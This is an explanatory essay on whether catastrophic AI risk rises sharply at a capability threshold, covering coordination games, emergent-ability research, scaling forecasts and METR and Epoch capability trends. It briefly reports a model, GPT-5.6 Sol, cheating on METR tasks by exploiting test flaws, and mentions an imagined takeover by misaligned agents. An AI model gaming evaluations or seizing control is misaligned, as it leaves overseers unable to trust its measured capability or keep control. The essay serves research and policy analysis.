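# Does catastrophic AI risk have a sharp threshold, or does it rise continuously with capability?

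## What would it mean for AI danger to have a threshold?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm far beyond ordinary accidents and crimes: mass deaths, economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, or an irreversible loss of human control. The danger plausibly grows as AI systems become more capable. It could stay low until systems reach a critical level and then jump, or it could rise a little with every improvement, with no critical level.

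A single essay can describe AI danger both as having a threshold and as rising continuously with capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. He wrote of gaining a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability", which is threshold language. He also imagined a swarm of misaligned AI agents taking over the internet within 6–12 months, with damage that would keep increasing as AI became more powerful.

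The difference matters most to people who want rivals to hold back together. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They noted that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Rivals who want to slow down together have to agree on what they will not do, and some limits are much easier to agree on than others. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about poison gas in the Second World War, in a passage that Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reprints. A limit of "some gas" leads to arguments about how much, where and against whom, which "no gas" avoids. Schelling called an obvious point of agreement like this a focal point. *Insights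 from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* gives the example of two people dividing a pie, where someone who demands 52.3% has to justify the number but someone who demands half does not.

If AI danger jumps at a visible level, that level is an obvious candidate for a limit like "no gas", whereas if danger rises continuously, every proposed limit looks somewhat arbitrary, like 52.3%. The analogy is imperfect, though, because "no gas" worked by being conspicuous, even though the first shell of gas was not vastly more harmful than the last shell of high explosive.

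### Capability, harm and the risk curve

Capability here means what an AI system can do, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), by the length of the tasks it can finish, or by an index that combines several measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, a definition common in other industries. For example, a 1% yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people is a risk of ten expected deaths a year.

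The risk curve plots expected harm against capability for a given state of safeguards and defences. That condition matters because the same capability can lead to different amounts of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also depends on who uses a system and in what setting. For example, a model that can find software flaws can help the people who patch the software, but it can also help a criminal group attack it.

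Researchers have started to estimate such curves for cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) aims to produce statements such as "a model that scores above X on this benchmark means, with 90% confidence, expected damage above $1 billion a year". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the risk in nine attack scenarios at a baseline level, with the best AI systems of the time, and with systems that can reliably do everything in the chosen benchmarks. In seven of the nine, the second level raised the estimated risk above the baseline, and the third raised it significantly further. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Even if the numbers were perfect, three points could not show whether risk rises gradually between the second and third levels or jumps somewhere between them.

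### Four questions

Arguments about "smooth" or "sudden" AI risk tend to slide between four questions:

- Does capability grow smoothly over time?
- Does risk grow smoothly with capability?
- Does risk therefore grow smoothly over time?
- Does anyone know where the steep part lies, if there is one?

Consider a river rising behind a levee. The water may climb a steady centimetre an hour, and the town stays dry until the water reaches the top. The rise is smooth in time, the damage is anything but smooth in the height of the water, and so the flood is sudden. The opposite case exists too. A surge that covers a gently sloping meadow in ten minutes is also sudden, though no single centimetre of height did much harm. In symbols, the speed at which risk changes is a product:

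dR/dt = (dR/dC) × (dC/dt)

where R is risk, C capability and t time. Either factor can produce a spike.

So evidence about one factor does not settle the product. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei describes "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the swings in public mood. Lockwood takes this to mean that the trend is jagged close up and smooth from a distance. Even if that is right, it describes how capability changes over time and leaves open whether danger has a threshold as capability increases.

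A threshold can be sharp even if nobody knows where it is. Suppose a developer is sure that danger will jump somewhere in the next ten model generations and thinks each generation equally likely. The developer's probability of having passed the jump then rises by ten percentage points per generation, even though the danger itself rises all at once. A gradually rising expert forecast is therefore poor evidence that the danger is gradual. Not knowing where the threshold is may also keep it from serving as a focal point for coordination. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026), which studies games in which a group must reach a shared target to avoid disaster, starts from this problem.

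### How steep is sharp?

A simple formula puts both pictures on one scale. The logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that starts near zero, rises, and levels off:

R(C) = Rmax / (1 + exp(−(C − T)/w))

R(C) is the expected harm at capability C, and Rmax is the ceiling that the harm approaches at very high capability. T is the threshold, the capability at which the harm is half of Rmax and the curve is steepest. The parameter w sets how stretched out the rise is, so it measures sharpness as a number, and exp is the exponential function. Nobody has fitted this curve to data on AI catastrophe, and the real curve may have no ceiling or several steps.

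The width of the threshold is the range of capability over which most of the rise in harm occurs, taken here as the rise from 10% to 90% of the maximum. Harm is at 10% when exp(−(C − T)/w) equals 9, so C = T − w ln 9. By symmetry, it is at 90% when C = T + w ln 9. The width is therefore 2w ln 9, or about 4.4w.

If capability is measured in model generations, with one unit being the typical step from one flagship model to its successor, then w = 0.1 gives a width of 0.44, less than half a generation, and w = 2 gives a width of 8.8, nearly nine generations. In the narrow case, a model half a generation below T carries 0.7% of the maximum harm, and its successor, half a generation above T, carries 99.3%. In the wide case, the same two models carry 44% and 56%, even though the curve is steepest there.

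Capability has no natural scale, so stretching or squeezing the horizontal axis can make any rising risk curve look like a cliff or a ramp. A threshold's width is therefore best measured in a unit that matters for decisions. Model generations are a reasonable choice, since companies decide about training and release roughly in those steps. However, generations differ in size, and a large one can jump past a threshold that a smaller one would have landed on.

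The precision of tests matters in the same way. Suppose evaluators can place a model only to within half a generation, and their best estimate is half a generation below T. The model could then be anywhere from one generation below T to exactly at T. On the wide curve, the harm would be between 38% and 50% of the maximum, a tolerable error. On the narrow curve, it could be anywhere from less than 0.01% to 50%, so the evaluators would learn almost nothing they need to know.

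The wide curve also gives more warning. Five generations before T, it is already at 7.6% of the maximum, enough for smaller incidents to occur and for people to learn from them. The narrow curve is practically flat until the last generation.

### Steep rises, tipping points and policy lines

"Threshold" has at least three uses in writing about AI, and a steep rise in the risk curve is only one of them.

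A tipping point is a threshold past which change feeds on itself and is hard to undo. Past that point, returning to the earlier level of capability does not restore the earlier level of safety. A sharp rise in risk need not be a tipping point. If a model suddenly makes some kind of fraud easy and the developer withdraws the model, the fraud may well subside. Leo Gao of OpenAI, commenting on *Pacing the Frontier*, described a tipping point when he compared AI that builds better AI to a nuclear chain reaction that reaches a critical point.

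*The enrichment paradox* (2026) gives a worked example of a threshold, though it is a simulation and concerns people's dependence on AI, not catastrophe. The model tracks how much people can still do unaided as AI capability rises from 0.50 to 0.99. Human capability stays above 0.80 while AI capability is below 0.80, then drops to 0.594 when AI capability reaches 0.85, near the steepest point of the fall. Agents that become dependent tend to stay dependent. In the model's averaged equations, the independent state loses its stability only when AI capability reaches 1.0, and does so smoothly. In the simulation of individual agents, random fluctuations tip people into dependence sooner.

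The remaining use of "threshold" is for a line drawn by policy, which need not correspond to any feature of the danger. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A capability threshold is something a model can do that triggers extra safeguards, and a risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Older industries have long set risk thresholds at levels where nothing physical changes. British nuclear regulators, for example, call a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Participants at a meeting reported in OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledged that deciding how safe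 is safe enough involves judgements of value as well as of fact.

Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes "intolerable risk thresholds", red lines and companies' capability thresholds as marking a measurable point where specific dangerous scenarios become possible. Some may do that, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers commonly use capability as a proxy for risk. A threshold set on a proxy can fall anywhere on the actual risk curve, including where risk barely changes. Companies' safety tiers have the same problem.

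### Safeguards move the curve

Anthropic has defined a capability threshold relative to its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's policy of the time, under which a threshold signals a meaningful increase in risk "if the model remains under the existing set of safeguards". With better safeguards, the same model might not increase risk meaningfully.

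Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of disaster from building AI is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards and how developers test them, and whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully developers train it and how well they can inspect its inner workings. Amodei runs an AI company, so he has an interest in the view that careful companies make AI safe, but his narrower point, that the risk does not depend on the model alone, is hard to dispute. In the logistic formula, a safeguard that makes misuse harder raises T, and a defence that limits the damage, such as vaccine stocks or quickly patched software, lowers Rmax. If someone stole the model weights and stripped out the safeguards, T would fall again.

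The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build this movement into their mathematics. Their model has a level of safety that advances at a steady rate, and what counts is D, the distance by which the most capable AI has outrun it. As long as D is zero or negative, the risk of disaster is zero. Above that, the risk per unit of time is

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D)

where λ₀ is a jump at the boundary and φ is a part that starts at zero and never falls as D grows. Set φ to zero and the danger is a pure step; set λ₀ to zero and let φ rise, and it is a climb with no jump. The formula also allows for both at once, which seems a sensible thing to allow for. Because λ is a rate, a model that has outrun safety stays dangerous even if development stops, until safety catches up.

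### Two games

Whether the danger has a threshold matters for restraint because it can change which game rivals are playing. In a prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, so the only stable outcome is that neither cooperates, even though both would be better off if both did. In a coordination game of the kind relevant here, each player wants to cooperate only if the other does. It is then stable for both to cooperate or for neither to, and the difficulty is trusting the other player to cooperate.

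In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between states to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a coordination game, which they call a trust dilemma. The first row below uses their payoffs but swaps the two outcomes where the players choose differently, because their printed table reverses them relative to the game they describe in words. The second row changes one number to make the game a prisoners' dilemma. Each entry is player A's payoff, and the game is the same from B's side.

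| Game | Both hold back | A holds back, B races | A races, B holds back | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoners' dilemma | 10 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

A's choice depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff is 12, A races even when certain that B will hold back. If it is 2, A does better to hold back whenever the probability p that B holds back is above one in nine, since restraint gives A 10p and racing gives 2p + (1 − p). A risk curve that jumps just beyond the agreed limit could lower the payoff from 12 towards 2, because whoever races ahead alone also faces the danger.

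Observers disagree about which row describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, classifies capability races as a prisoners' dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the trust problem. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, writes that AI companies see slowing down as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which a company won't slow down without some assurance that its rival won't take advantage. But such assurance would be enough only in a coordination game. In a true prisoners' dilemma, a company would race even if it were sure its rival would slow down.

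Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the stakes vary instead of choosing between the rows. In their model of two states, racing is the only stable outcome when both see the harm from losing control of AI as small compared with the advantage of winning, a case that includes the prisoners' dilemma. When the perceived harm is greater, the states can face a coordination game, and when it is greater still, each prefers to pause whatever the other does.

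## Do AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Their average error at this task, called the pretraining loss, falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Formulas called scaling laws describe this decline. But harm comes from particular abilities rather than from a low loss itself, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether those abilities improve as smoothly as the loss.

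### The jumps of 2022

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

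The largest GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that the architecture might be to blame. They had misread the result. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test with about eight times as much compute and no major change of architecture.

These models were far weaker than current ones, and the scale at which an ability appeared varied between models. Google's LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower the scale required. They also acknowledged that a test that gives credit only for a perfect answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where an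 answer has no intermediate steps to get wrong.

### How smooth steps make a steep rise

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that objection into a theory. Suppose a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p. The chance of getting the first two right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

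P(success) = p^n

if errors on different steps are independent. In a sum, each digit of the answer is a step. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that real errors are not independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published jumps quite well.

| Success per step (p) | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0.0001% | about 0 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | about 0 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
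| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Someone who tests a model only on 100-step tasks will see almost no successes as its chance of completing each step rises from 0.50 to 0.90, but will see it succeed more than a third of the time once that chance reaches 0.99.

Measured in model generations, the rise is less sharp than it looks in the table. A 100-step task reaches 10% success when the error rate per step falls to 2.3%, and 90% success when it falls to 0.11%. If each generation halves the error rate, that takes a little over four generations. A 20-step task needs the error rate to fall from 10.9% to 0.53%, which also takes a little over four. So under this assumption, longer tasks become feasible later, but their success rates take about as long to rise. Error rates would have to fall much faster for the rise to be sudden. If they fell tenfold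 per generation, it would take about 1.3 generations.

The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes, and a new skill of that kind could produce a real jump. If a model with p = 0.90 becomes able to spot every failed step and retry it once, its effective p rises to 0.99, and its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 12% to 82%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their theory on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens instead of by complete correctness, the jump disappeared. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance, by a margin too small for the original tests to detect. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200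 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. By choosing a strict enough score, they also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had thought it occurred.

This is good evidence that many of the 2022 jumps came from the scoring, though it does not show that all of them did. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Thresholds that survive a smoother score

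Some jumps remain when scores are plotted against pretraining loss instead of model size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 30 models, all trained on the same mix of English and Chinese text, on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart and two versions of a set of school maths problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2.

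Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exam sets with two continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the correct answer stayed flat until loss fell to the same threshold. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities, improved before the threshold. Schaeffer's group had used this metric to make jumps disappear. But the early improvement came from the models becoming less confident in wrong answers, and they still scored no better than the 0.75 that results from giving 25% to each of four options.

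Scores began to climb at a loss of 2.2, but they rose gradually rather than jumping. That figure means little for models trained on other texts, because losses on different training texts are not comparable. Du and colleagues also warn that new tipping points are not guaranteed at larger scales.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to see such corners coming. Finetuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Using partly trained versions of an open model family with 3 to 13 billion parameters, they found that finetuning moves the corner to weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They fitted

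E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of finetuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Letting D shrink to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast of when a model will show the ability without finetuning. On four benchmarks the forecast landed within 0.1 units of loss, and in some cases it worked from models with a quarter of the compute that the ability required.

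The shift may matter more for safety than the forecast. Evaluators who test a model only by prompting it may place it below a threshold that it would cross after training on a few hundred examples, which anyone with access to the weights can do.

### The part that luck plays

The dispute so far concerned single training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters. Some models had learned a general method of addition, and the others mostly failed.

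Zhao and colleagues still found the clusters when they switched to a continuous loss, so the all-or-nothing score had not created them. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, while the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model per size, as nearly everyone does, could see a jump or a smooth rise depending on the random seed.

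The one abrupt change came with added layers. Single-layer models never learned the general method, however wide they were, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. This looks like a true minimum capacity, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. An ability may therefore need a smaller model than published curves suggest.

To get closer to real language models, Zhao and colleagues took models from the open Qwen2.5 family, randomised the upper part of each network, and trained them further on mixes of news and exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model failed even to answer in the right format. With 10%, the copies split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored at or above chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at or above chance every time with 10%. The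 ordinary training loss showed no such split.

These models are small or partly rebuilt, and nobody can afford to train a flagship model 80 times to see whether it behaves the same way. If it does, the chance that a model will have a dangerous ability, as estimated before training, could rise smoothly with size, say from 30% to 40%, even though each finished model either has the ability or lacks it.

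A developer could still look for warning signs during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 identical two-layer models from different seeds on an artificial language and recorded when each became able to continue a repeated sequence. That ability depends on a simpler component, which attends to the previous token. Models that formed this component earlier also tended to gain the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977), and its formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training. An alarm based on the loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the jump as it happened.

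Howe then built a language in which the simpler component is useful for other reasons, and trained ten models that could not acquire the full ability. The alarm falsely went off for all ten, but combining it with an early behavioural signal removed the false alarms. The method works in very small models, for an ability whose mechanism researchers already understand. Nobody has a similar understanding of most of the abilities that people worry about.

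### How far ahead prediction works

A single ability is harder to forecast than the average of many. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) accurately predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average score across a set of tasks, but its predictions for single tasks were much noisier. An average can look smooth even when it combines many small jumps at different scales, which is the idea behind the quantization model of scaling.

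In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined the 46 tasks in that data and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. The other 61% included sudden jumps, or "breakthroughs", but also tasks where performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was noisy, or had no visible trend. The results also depended on details of the set-up. A test of common sense improved smoothly in one group's experiments and erratically in another's, and one reading test seemed to have no trend because the models in one experiment covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues describe this unpredictability as a finding about current practice, and say better methods might overcome it.

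Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, showed that better methods do help. The usual approach predicts the loss from compute and then the score from the loss, so errors build up over the two stages. They predicted the score directly:

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, adjusted for guessing where necessary, C here is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This has the same form as Schaeffer's model of a multi-step task. They ran 130 experiments with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the law to the smaller runs and predicted scores on 12 benchmarks at up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two percentage points, and the worst, on school maths problems, was 5.6.

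The conditions explain much of the difference from the 39%. Krajewski and colleagues held the mix of training data fixed and, when fitting the law, left out runs that scored within five points of chance. They report that forecasts become reliable only once compute passes a level that differs from task to task. So the law can predict how an ability will grow after it has begun to show, but is little help before then. Data can matter as much as compute. Models that the team trained on web text alone stayed at chance on code and maths.

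In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) got a signal from models that still fail by having them read expert solutions. A model that cannot solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial next step when shown the earlier ones. This is close to measuring p, the chance of getting one step right, while p^n, the chance of getting all n steps right, is still near zero. The researchers computed 80 statistics of this kind and learned which combinations track real performance. On six hard reasoning benchmarks, the resulting score's ranking of 18 models had a correlation of 0.81 with their true ranking, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss.

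The same approach ranked 25 sets of training data for a one-billion-parameter model, using much smaller models and about a ten-thousandth of the compute that direct testing would need. It also forecast accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of other methods. Patel and colleagues' method requires a written solution for every problem, which is easy to get for exams, but for a dangerous task someone would have to write down how to do it.

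If a new generation uses ten times the compute of the last, Snell's fourfold lead gives about 0.6 of a generation of warning, Krajewski's about 0.8 and Patel's about 1.3. Forecasts for particular tasks can reach further. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average results on a set of programming problems from models with as little as a thousandth of the compute, though results on single problems did not always follow the trend. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which trains a network to extrapolate from past training runs, still describes reliable prediction on specific tasks as a challenge. Nearly all of this work concerns pretraining, and later stages of training can change a model's scores considerably.

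### When the harm is all or nothing

The metric argument is weaker when the subject is danger, because choosing a smoother score doesn't change how much harm a model can do. Snell and colleagues point out that in many settings that matter for policy, the quantity of interest may itself be discontinuous. In a multi-step cyberattack, for example, getting 19 of 20 steps right may achieve nothing. Exact success is then the right metric for harm, and the steep rise it shows is real. Schaeffer's group allow for this, since they accept that the best metric depends on what people care about.

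The reply is correct for some harms and weaker for others. A fraud that deceives 3% of its targets does roughly 3% of the damage of one that deceives everyone, so an average score describes it well. Partial ability is also useful when a human expert can supply the one step that a model gets wrong. And a model that can easily be rerun becomes dangerous at a lower level of ability. If it completes a 100-step task 0.6% of the time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the target and on whether anyone notices the first few.

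Suppose researchers settled the debate in Schaeffer's favour and found that every ability improves smoothly on a suitable metric. Evaluators could then track progress on the separate steps of a dangerous task long before any model completed it. They still could not conclude that danger rises smoothly, because some harms occur only if a model completes the whole task.

The philosopher Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that debates over metrics and loss thresholds miss what makes an ability emergent, which is that it belongs to a network as a whole and to none of its parts, as recognising cats does. That may well be true, but it settles very little about danger, because a property of the whole can develop slowly. Even if an ability does appear all at once, harm need not jump with it. Three-digit addition, for example, arrived abruptly in GPT-3 without putting anyone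 in danger. A sudden ability brings sudden danger if it was the only thing missing for someone who already had the motive and the other means. Whether it was depends on attackers and defences, which none of these experiments measured.

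## Has frontier AI progress been smooth over time?

Experiments on emergent abilities compare models of different sizes, most of them small. Companies and governments instead watch the best model that exists at each date. If there is a dangerous level of capability, how suddenly AI could reach it depends on how steadily the best model improves. Much of the evidence on this comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

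### Two ways to measure general capability

A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, relating a model's overall capability to its expected score, and infers how hard each benchmark is from the scores of models tested on several of them. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The scale has no maximum, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it.

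The record stood at 122 with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, according to Globaia. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous high.

METR measures capability in human working time, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Experts first do a set of tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

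P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance that the model completes a task of length t, where length is the time the task takes a human, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI spends on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeds on a third, always fails on a third, and has mixed results on the rest.

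In January 2026, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since its record began in 2019, and every 130.8 days for models since 2023. Its newest measurements appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, just inside the uncertainty range for January's 130.8-day estimate, which started at 107 days.

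Epoch AI's index and the time horizon agree rather well. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. Epoch finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which at that ratio would mean 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days.

### Where the measures run out

By early 2026, METR's older set of tasks had too few hard problems to measure the best models well. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR calls measurements above that length unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set includes much longer tasks, but METR had to estimate how long most of them would take people. GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated,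 exploiting flaws in the tests so often that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

Measurement error affects the estimated growth rate of AI time horizons less than it affects the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

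Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' time horizon rose from roughly 3 minutes to 30 between March 2023 and October 2024, doubling in nearly eight months on average, and reached 5 hours by November 2025, doubling about every four months. The later progress was therefore faster even on METR's scale, and Fithian's correction would make the speed-up larger.

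The ECI has no ceiling, but it depends on having benchmarks that the best models have not mastered. Developers can also train models to do well on the benchmarks it uses. Its scores for new models are imprecise too. Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, the leader at the end of 2025, ran from 151.5 to 158.4.

A steady rise on either scale need not mean a steady rise in useful work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate that the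 models' time horizons on real research, at 80% success, are 33 and 41 times shorter than the charts imply. He adds that the gap is widening. If he is right, the capability employers see in practice has been growing more slowly than the trend lines suggest, though slower growth can still be smooth.

### The change of pace in 2024

Progress can be uneven because capability jumps or because it starts climbing at a different rate. The best-documented irregularity is a change of rate.

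Epoch AI fitted one straight line, then two joined lines, to the scores of the 17 models that set records between December 2021 and December 2025. The two joined lines fitted better, with the slope rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024. They also fitted better in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on how heavily the researchers penalised the extra parameters. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The researchers didn't test a smoothly accelerating curve, which might fit as well. The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

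With four years of data, Epoch could date a near doubling of the pace only to within about a year and a half, so detecting a new break in the trend within weeks would be difficult.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to do so in April 2026. Its version of the capabilities index includes internal benchmarks, so the scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, its models scored close to a trend line rising 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it some five months ahead of the trend.

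Anthropic also estimated how much steeper the trend had become, and got two very different answers. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the break at Opus 4.6 it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times. The reason is mostly arithmetic. If a model lies J points above the old line at a time Δt after the supposed break, a line that reaches it must gain an extra

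J / Δt

points a year. Mythos Preview came 134 days after Opus 4.5 and 61 days after Opus 4.6, so the same 5.8 points become about 16 extra points a year in one case and 35 in the other. A break placed a week before the announcement would have given about 300. Anthropic's fits used the other models too, so their slopes differ from this sum, but a single high score drives both.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which lay about 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual scatter.

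Model size may explain why Mythos scored above the trend line while Opus 4.7 stayed on it. Leaked information described Mythos as the first of a new tier of models larger than Opus. A larger model would score higher even if the pace of research hadn't changed, and a new model of the old size would score about where Opus 4.7 did. If so, the jump happens once, and later large models improve from the higher level at the old rate. But Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic may have trained it partly on Mythos's outputs, and it may have needed that help to stay on the trend line.

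A lasting acceleration would look the same in April, but by autumn the difference would show because the gap to the old trend line would have kept growing. The obvious cause would be AI speeding up AI research. Opus 4.7 doesn't rule this out, because nine days is far too short for a stronger model to improve its successors. METR looked for such an effect in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

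Anthropic may also have sped up later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist splits the public index by company and finds that the industry's change of pace in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show no speed-up that year, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. On this account, each company doubled its pace once, when it began large-scale training of reasoning models, and the industry's pace never quadrupled.

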